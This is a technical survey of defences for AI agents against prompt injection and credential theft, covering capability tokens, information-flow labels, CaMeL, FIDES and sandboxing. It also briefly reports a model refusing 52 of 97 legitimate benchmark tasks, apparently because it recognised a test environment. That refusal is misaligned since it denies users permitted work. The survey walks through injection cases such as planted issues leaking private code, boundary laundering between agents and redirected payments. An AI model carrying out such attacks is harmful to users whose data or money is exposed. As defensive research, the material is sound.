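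The July revision did not change this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the revision's six authorization changes clarify established OAuth practice, such as checking which authorization server sent a response. The larger problem, which Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026) acknowledges, is that authorization still assumes a person is present to approve access in a browser, while many agents run in the cloud for users who are away. Developers often give those agents pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

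One remedy, an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, is already stable. A company's login system vouches for its employees, so they need not approve each server separately. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes this approach as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. Keeping access narrow then depends on the company's central policy.

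Other remedies are still plans. In a November update, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists token exchange, separate agent identities and a method called DPoP as priorities. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, but DPoP also requires the client to sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token can't be used without that key. The project has moved its next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and describes its plans as current thinking, not commitments.

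The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NIST now offers a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further comments on a rolling basis. The centre builds reference designs from commercial products, so the project will probably produce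 a worked example for companies to copy, but NIST has not yet published one for agents.

### Narrowing a token for a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to sub-agents. If the main agent gives a sub-agent a copy of its token, the sub-agent can do everything the main agent can. A capability token can prevent this, because its holder can pass on a weaker version but not a stronger one.

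In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system of this kind for MCP tools. For each tool call, the agent requests a token from a policy engine, which is ordinary software. The token names one agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The engine signs the token, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

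The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- the system has not quarantined the agent for suspicious behaviour;
- the requested tool is in the catalogue;
- sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source;
- the policy allows the agent's stated purpose for that tool;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent already holds any tokens that the policy requires first;
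- the new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The stated purpose offers little protection by itself, because the model supplies it and an attacker may control what the model writes. The check on arguments is stronger. The engine blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears in a document the agent has read but not in the user's request or another trusted field.

When an agent delegates, the system compares the new token with its parent. If the parent has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's values must satisfy

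a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

A supervisor that may read one repository ten times in the next 30 seconds could let a worker read it four times in the next 20 seconds, but could not let the worker write anything or read another repository. The gateway checks every link in the chain back to the original token, so revoking the supervisor's token also disables the worker's.

Because these rules require the resource to stay the same, a supervisor with a token for a whole mailbox cannot pass on access to a single folder, so the original token has to be narrow already. The rules also compare each child with its parent separately, so a supervisor with ten calls left could give ten to each of two workers unless the gateway also counted the workers' calls together.

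Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). Shi and colleagues had also tested Progent on AgentDojo.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Change in legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
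| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted. The zeros are impressive, but each comes from a single run, and the attacks came from existing benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to defeat AgentCap. Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, though they finalised them before the tests. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, AgentCap completed 78% of tasks and Progent 68%. The setup gave AgentCap an advantage, because a model wrote Progent's rules during the test.

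There is much less evidence on delegation. Suresh and Gao tested it in small scenarios they designed themselves, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in another session. The protection comes from a fixed comparison of a few values, so the small number of attempts matters less than it would for a classifier, and the main risk is errors in the code or the policy. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not a concern.

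The trust score could cause more trouble in practice. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal cuts it by 30%, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. Each normal outcome then closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and the agent needs 79 of them to get back to 0.8, the score the sample banking policy requires for a payment. With these settings, a single mistaken refusal would stop the agent from paying anyone for the rest of most tasks.

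### Deciding whether a right can leak

Before deploying agents that delegate to one another, a developer would like to know whether any sequence of steps could give an agent a right it should never have. No method can answer this question for every system.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might access, and each cell lists its rights. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. A right leaks if some command can add it to a cell that did not contain it.

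Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems that keep access rights in a table and change them by commands. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the table to simulate an arbitrary computer program. The cells store the program's memory, each command performs one of its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right can leak could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

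The result applies to the general case, but restricted systems can be much easier to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found that the question is decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. It is also decidable if commands cannot create new rows or columns, because the table then has finitely many possible states, though checking them may take impractically long.

AgentCap's delegation rules make it far simpler to work out whether an agent could ever hold a particular token. Every delegated token has the same action and resource as the original, and the remaining depth falls at each step, so chains cannot grow forever. A worker could hold a token to send money only if the engine could issue one to the worker, or to an agent from which permitted delegations lead to the worker within the depth limit. An analyst can check this with a finite search through the policy.

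Suresh and Gao's analyser performs related checks before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it examined all 28 pairs and found that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It also found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a token that another rule prohibited. The checks cover permissions but not the flow of information, so a supervisor that may read the payroll can still copy a salary into a message to a worker that may not read it.

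### Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

An attacker who steals a token with narrow permissions can still do harm with it. If the token is in the model's context, the model can repeat it in a reply or tool call, and any log of the conversation contains a copy. Storing the token in an environment variable keeps it out of the conversation, but programs the agent starts normally inherit the variable, including code the agent has just written.

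*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's hosted service for running agents first ran the agent's code in the same container as its credentials. An attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but judged them insufficient, because they rely on an assumption about what a model cannot do with limited access, and models keep improving.

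It moved the credentials outside the sandbox instead. When the agent calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from a vault, adds it to the request and contacts the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential.

Anthropic handles Git, which developers use to track and share code, differently. It uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then builds the token into the connection so that the agent can send and receive changes without handling the token. Git can store a token in a configuration file that other programs on the same machine can read, so the token is out of the agent's reach only if something outside the sandbox adds it.

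According to VentureBeat, NemoClaw, Nvidia's system for confining agents, keeps the keys for calling models outside the sandbox but passes tokens for Slack, Telegram and Discord into it as environment variables. Rules on network traffic make those tokens harder to send out, but code in the sandbox can still read them.

A proxy prevents credential theft better than misuse. In the GitHub case, a proxy would have kept the user's token secret but still added it to the requests that leaked the private code. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) notes that traditional access controls likewise do not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. The proxy is still a good place to prevent misuse because every request passes through it, but it needs rules about which requests to allow. Narrow permissions are therefore still necessary when the proxy, rather than the agent, holds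 the credential.

### Separating proposals from privileges

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that the employee who requests a payment should not also approve it. For agents, it means that the component proposing an action does not hold the credential or privilege needed to carry it out.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design with four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor holds the privileges but runs only what the gate has approved. An auditor later reviews a log that the agent cannot edit.

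Testing exposed two weaknesses in the approvals. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so the agent could change the file after approval. Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents and had the executor check them again just before running it. That second check raised the block rate for tampering and forged approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. The executor had also accepted some approvals more than once. Making each approval valid for a single use raised the block rate for reuse from 77.8% to 100%.

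Jing then compared several designs on 117 attempts to get a dangerous command past the rules. When the agent ran commands directly, 98.3% succeeded. A simple gate that checked the command's text reduced this to 43.6%. The full set of roles still let 30.8% through, and adding the operating system's sandbox reduced that to 7.7%. These figures assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate asks for a person's approval, so an attentive human might do better.

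The complete system also blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). All six refusals happened because the sandbox blocked work in folders where the gate allowed it, so better coordination between the two might remove some of them.

For comparison, Jing told three recent models to seek approval before any dangerous action, with no other control in place. The models blocked at most one of 30 legitimate tasks, but let through between 89.8% and 100% of the attempts to evade the rules. Jing tested the models on fewer cases, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is too large for the smaller sample to explain.

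The 7.7% figure is less certain than it looks, because Jing estimated it with a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 usable cases (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had predicted five other cases, so the close agreement is partly luck. All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

The log also needed protection. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight programs, 31.32% were lost. An auditor reading that log could have missed an action without knowing that records were missing. Making the programs take turns stopped the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

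Jing did not test groups of agents that cooperate to evade the rules. Separation of duties works among employees because people cannot approve their own requests, but agents may be able to do so by passing a request to one another. Jing's gate avoids this by applying fixed rules, so an agent cannot gain approval through persuasion. A company that replaces the gate with a second language model loses that protection, especially if both models read the same untrusted text.

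## How can untrusted content be kept from directing an agent's actions?

Narrow permissions and hidden credentials limit what an attacker gains from a prompt injection, but a useful agent usually still has access to something worth stealing. Designers can also restrict what an agent does after it has read untrusted text, or keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

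According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The GitHub server in the Invariant Labs demonstration provided all three through its access to private repositories, public issues and public pull requests.

The channels through which an agent can leak data can be hard to spot. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can hide stolen data in the address. Willison observes that companies usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the channel. They cannot do this for users who connect tools from several makers, since one tool may read the private data and another may send it out.

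Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data out.

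Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message and forwards the user's inbox to the sender. A developer could keep out untrusted content by letting the assistant process only messages from trusted senders. To protect private data, the developer could run the assistant without any, for example in a test environment. To restrict what the assistant sends, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have the user approve each draft. Each restriction has a drawback for the user. For example, a sales team would have little use for an assistant that ignores strangers' emails.

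In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that the rule treats the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if untrusted text leads it to change something. Whether the rule covers a particular case depends on how broadly the developer defines a "sensitive system". Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

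### Why one session matters

Anything in a model's context can influence everything it produces afterwards. Once the GitHub assistant has read a stranger's issue, nobody can tell from a later tool call whether the user's request or the issue prompted it, so it is safest to assume that the issue may have influenced every later call in the session. Similarly, any message the assistant writes after opening a private file may contain part of that file.

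It makes little difference whether the agent reads the private repository or the malicious issue first. If it opened the repository for a legitimate reason and read the issue an hour later, the private code would still be in its context and could be leaked. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session avoids this because no context holds both the code and the issue. However, if the agent saves notes from one session and reads them in the next, the notes can carry the malicious text into the new session.

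An agent can also change configuration within a session if it gives up one capability before gaining another. In Meta's example, an agent begins with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses external communication before it opens internal systems. Software outside the model must enforce the switch. Otherwise, a page the agent read earlier could lead it to switch back.

### Labels and the rule they enforce

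An ordinary token doesn't reflect earlier calls, so other software has to record what the session has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by attaching a label to every piece of data. Information-flow control, an established security technique, uses such labels to decide where data may go.

In the simplest version, a label has two parts. Integrity is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and confidentiality is either L (public) or H (secret). When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part. The symbol ⊔ stands for this operation, so that

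(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

The label of a context containing n messages is the join of the messages' labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. The model's output gets the label of the whole context because nobody can trace precisely which messages influenced it. One untrusted message therefore makes the context untrusted for the rest of the session.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules:

- it allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments have integrity T;
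- it allows a call that publishes data only if the data has confidentiality L.

In the GitHub case, the labels develop as follows, if the software treats reading as harmless and the user's own code as trusted.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the public issues | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| The assistant reads the issues | (U, L) | (U, L) |
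| The malicious issue leads it to read a private repository | (T, H) | (U, H) |
| It tries to create a public pull request | Blocked | (U, H) |

The pull request breaks both rules, because its contents come from a context that is untrusted and contains secret data. The assistant can still give the user the summary, since Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless.

Each rule also covers cases the other misses. The confidentiality rule alone would not prevent the issue from leading the assistant to delete a public file, because the deletion reveals no secrets. With only the integrity rule, the assistant could publish private code if its context contained no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues consider such a release acceptable in some systems, because the user presumably intended it.

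Companies need more than two levels of confidentiality, so a label can list the people who may read a document. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends an email, the software checks that every recipient is on the list.

### Separating the planner from the reader

These rules make an ordinary agent safe but severely limit what it can do. If the user asks the assistant to post its summary as a comment, the software blocks the comment because the assistant has read the issues. The assistant could post it only if the model that chooses its actions had never read the issues.

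In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted text from directing an agent's actions. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model plans the work and calls tools without ever seeing that text. Suppose the task is to find an address in a document and send an email to it. The quarantined model finds the address, ordinary software stores it in a variable, and the privileged model requests an email to the address in that variable. The software fills in the real address only when it makes the call.

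*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes this idea among six patterns that share one principle. After an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns differ in how much they let the agent do and in what an attacker can still influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
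|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any outside text | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
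| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt from the context before the model replies | The first action, which the model chooses while the prompt is still there |

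Unlike the others, the last pattern addresses malicious text in the user's own prompt. The user may have copied this text from a website.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their patterns stop agents from attempting arbitrary tasks. This restriction suits a customer-service bot with three possible answers much better than it suits a coding assistant. They matched only one of their six patterns, the dual model, to their software engineering case.

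### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known system to combine a written program with two models. Willison wrote that he had seen little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years until Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the system in detail and test it with more recent models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program that contains every step the agent might take. For the GitHub task, the program would fetch the issues from the named repository, have the quarantined model summarise them, and return the summary. The tool descriptions must specify the format of each tool's results, because the privileged model has to write code for results it doesn't see.

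A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits the records of all of them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a security policy. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The malicious issue reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The program has no step that opens a private repository, so the issue can spoil the summary but cannot cause the leak. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

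Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the program sends an alert whenever an issue mentions a security flaw, a stranger can trigger the alert by mentioning one in an issue. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation. The damage is limited if the branches are harmless, but if the program deletes a repository under some condition, a stranger can try to meet that condition.

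### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns data, the software compares the data's label with the label of the planner's context. If adding the data would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an email's trusted date but only a variable name in place of the body.

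The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it. Suppose the user wants a summary of the public issues sent to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the issues, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the variable holding the summary to the colleague. The planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, so only the message is untrusted. A policy can allow this combination, which the stricter rule that every argument must be trusted would block.

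Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text before it can continue. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and let the planner see it. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

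Costa and colleagues add the type of answer to the label, so a policy can distinguish a yes-or-no answer from a choice among several options or from free text. The developer has to decide how much untrusted influence to accept for each action. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted content may be acceptable for creating a calendar entry but too much influence for deleting an account.

### Tests on AgentDojo

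Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks on which Progent and AgentCap also reduced successful attacks. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 97 user tasks in four areas. Each task is paired with the attackers' goals for its area, for a total of 629 attack cases. A later version increases the attackers' goals for office work from six to 14, which brings the total to 949 cases.

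In each AgentDojo test case, the attacker's text sits where an agent would normally find outside text, such as in an email or a file. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives agents the attackers' goals as ordinary requests, to check that the agents can carry them out.

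Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, using the AgentDojo attack that worked best against that model. They also tested an ordinary agent with and without the label checks. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks each design completed without an attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
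| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent, but they also reduced how many tasks the agents completed. The variables in FIDES recovered some of that loss. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Without protection, the ordinary agent completed 84%. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

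The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data: they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. AgentDojo itself counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues discounted these after inspecting them by hand, along with other cases in which the software had blocked the call or the policy allowed the action.

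Two years after AgentDojo appeared, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, a version that divides each area's tools among several agents. Ilia Shumailov, a member of the team, also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, so the test is not fully independent. The team ran 949 attack cases for each of five models. In the middle column of results, each agent uses CaMeL separately. The last column adds multi-CaMeL, the team's method for protecting messages between agents.

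| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal. In the newer results, however, GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks and resisted every attack without CaMeL. AgentDojo is therefore no longer much use for measuring how well a defence protects the newest models. GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL, because AgentDojo's attacks are old and general. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they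 tried. The case for using CaMeL with the newest models rests on its design, which limits the possible tool calls whatever the quarantined model reads.

The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, after excluding 29 that no agent could complete as written. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models.

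Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so the figures don't include any added burden from a company's own rules. The results for Fable 5 on MultiAgentDojo are also hard to interpret, because the model refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks. The researchers suspect that it recognised features of a test environment built around attacks.

### Trust between agents

A system of agents can be unprotected even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. A coordinating agent received the user's request, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the same details to an outside email address.

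The first two agents followed their original programs. The coordinator had the data summarised without showing it to its own planner, then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent treated that whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

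They also proved that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from one parent. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to use any of its tools and pass on the result. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data has a child, a user can ask the agent to put the tool's result into the child's instructions. If the agent has a parent, a user can ask the parent to put the result into a second instruction to the same agent. Either way, some request lets untrusted text influence an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself.

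Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two channels to its child agents, one for instructions, which the child's planner reads, and one for variables, which the planner can use but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. To have a summary of that output sent, for example, the coordinator has to write "send the provided content to the recipient" and put the summary in a variable. Each variable is passed along with a record of where its value came from. When the agents used CaMeL separately, every successful attack used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of these attacks.

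The method requires each agent to have a clear parent. Agents that share a memory or send messages to one another as equals have no obvious user whose instructions they should trust. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest extending the same principle to such systems, so that data never becomes more trusted by moving between agents, but they have not proved that this works.

### Separating applications

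IsolateGPT divides an agent by application. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hub with spokes. Each tool runs in its own spoke with a dedicated model. The hub receives the user's request, plans the work and assigns each part to a spoke. This keeps one application's text out of the other applications' contexts, but the hub also relies on a language model. Ji and colleagues showed that text planted in a database the system consults can still cause actions the user never requested.

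The SEAgent framework uses mandatory access control, in which rules apply to every agent and no agent can change them. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with its security attributes. SEAgent then builds a graph of how information moves between them and checks each path against the rules. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

Ji and colleagues give the example of a smart home agent that can read messages left by guests and open the front door. Removing either permission would make the agent less useful. A rule about paths could let the owner open the door through the agent but block any attempt that follows from a guest's message. SEAgent also traces paths across several agents, so a less privileged agent cannot get round the rule by asking a more privileged one to open the door.

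No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In the same comparison, IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. Ji and colleagues ran the comparison and also developed SEAgent, so the size of the difference should be tested independently. They also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, which is often untrue for agents that use tools from the web.

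### Agents that click and type

CaMeL and FIDES need tools with clear meanings, such as "send a message to this person". But many agents control a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a click could post a comment or delete a project, depending on what is under it. The agent also has to see the page to choose where to click, so it can't work if the page is hidden from its planner.

ceLLMate avoids the first problem because it checks web requests instead of clicks. However the agent moves the mouse, posting a comment on GitLab issue 745 produces a web request to add a comment there. A rule can allow that request and refuse one that changes the project's settings. Software has to know what each request means, so ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how to derive these rules automatically from a user's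 request, which is the same difficulty that Progent and CapScope face with tool calls.

The rules limit what a malicious page can achieve but do not stop it from influencing the agent. If the task allows a comment on issue 745, text on the page could still change what the comment contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues take the term branch steering from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 paper by Foerster and colleagues on securing agents that use computers in this way.

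### What labels can miss

The protection depends on accurate tracking of untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a variable to 1 if an issue contains a certain word and leaves it at 0 otherwise. The variable then depends on the issue's text, even though the program never copied any of that text into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such indirect dependencies and leave the variable labelled as trusted, a fault that Multi-CaMeL inherits.

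*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyse how information moves through a program. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

FIDES has a similar gap. It blocks direct copying of secrets into public places, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the data behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these indirect flows because that would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

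### When the task depends on untrusted text

For some requests, the next step depends on what a document says. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in Alice's email, a planner that never reads the email cannot determine that the task requires Slack. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions or the final answer depends on what the agent finds. About 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

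Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most tasks that failed with CaMeL did so because the program was complete before the agent had read any data. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or equipment and returned data for similar ones instead. The parent agent's program continued with the wrong data because its planner had not allowed for a substitution and never read the reply.

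A developer can prepare for some of these cases by giving the quarantined model a fixed list of options. In FIDES, that model can classify an email as a request to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward a message, and the planner then follows the matching procedure. An attacker could cause the wrong choice but could not add an option to the list. However, the developer has to anticipate which actions will be useful. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

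Fixing the plan also does not protect against harmful data. An email can contain text that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will then deliver as planned. This may be a minor problem in a news summary, but it is serious when the data determines where money goes.

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent can tell from the request that it must read the file and then make the payment. But the account number is in the file, so anyone who can change the file can redirect the money without adding a step to the plan. A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would prevent this, but it would also block payment of a legitimate bill. To pay that bill safely, the agent must either get the account number from a trusted source, such as a list of known suppliers, or have a person check it before the money is sent.

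## What does it take to isolate the environment an agent runs in?

Labels and permissions control an agent's tool calls, but a program started by a tool call can act without making any more of them. If Dana asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the agent has to run the project's tests, and the test program can open files, start other programs and connect to the network. The harness can check the command that starts the tests, but not what the tests then do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, therefore recommends setting limits in the operating system, because every program depends on it for access to files and the network.

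### What a sandbox must confine

The sandbox's limits have to cover every process the agent starts and every process those start in turn. Otherwise a permitted program could launch a forbidden one. The limits should also cover the agent's helpers, such as local MCP servers and hooks (commands the agent's software runs automatically at set points, like when the user submits a prompt). Both often run outside the sandbox even when the agent's own commands run inside it.

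Dana's agent needs to change files in the project's folder, called the workspace, but rarely anywhere else. Some files outside the workspace contain commands that other programs run automatically. For example, a terminal runs a startup file each time it opens, so an unwanted line there can take effect long after the agent has finished. The agent's read access needs limits too, because developers' computers hold passwords and access keys. Even the workspace may contain some, so Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

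Limits on outbound network traffic keep programs from sending data to unapproved destinations and make it harder for an outsider to control the agent's machine. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that these limits work only when file access is limited too. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and if only the network is restricted, the agent can alter system files to regain access to it.

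Neither limit fully protects a secret that is already inside the sandbox. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026), NVIDIA's security testers describe agents that could not send data over the network but still revealed credentials in their chat replies. A sandbox should therefore start with no credentials, and a proxy outside it can add the ones a task requires, as Anthropic's hosted service does.

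A sandbox also has to limit memory, processing time and disk space, since a faulty program can use them up and stop everything else on the machine. One of Anthropic's example configurations allows 2 gigabytes of memory, two processors and 100 processes. These limits must be enforced from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights inside it could remove any limits set there.

Finally, the operator has to decide what to keep after the task ends. A sandbox that runs for months collects downloaded packages, cached credentials and code from earlier projects, all of which an attacker could use. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding a long-lived one on a schedule, for example weekly. If Dana wants to keep the agent's work, she can use an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer that she can inspect and then apply or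 discard. Deleting the sandbox does not undo changes to a folder shared with her computer.

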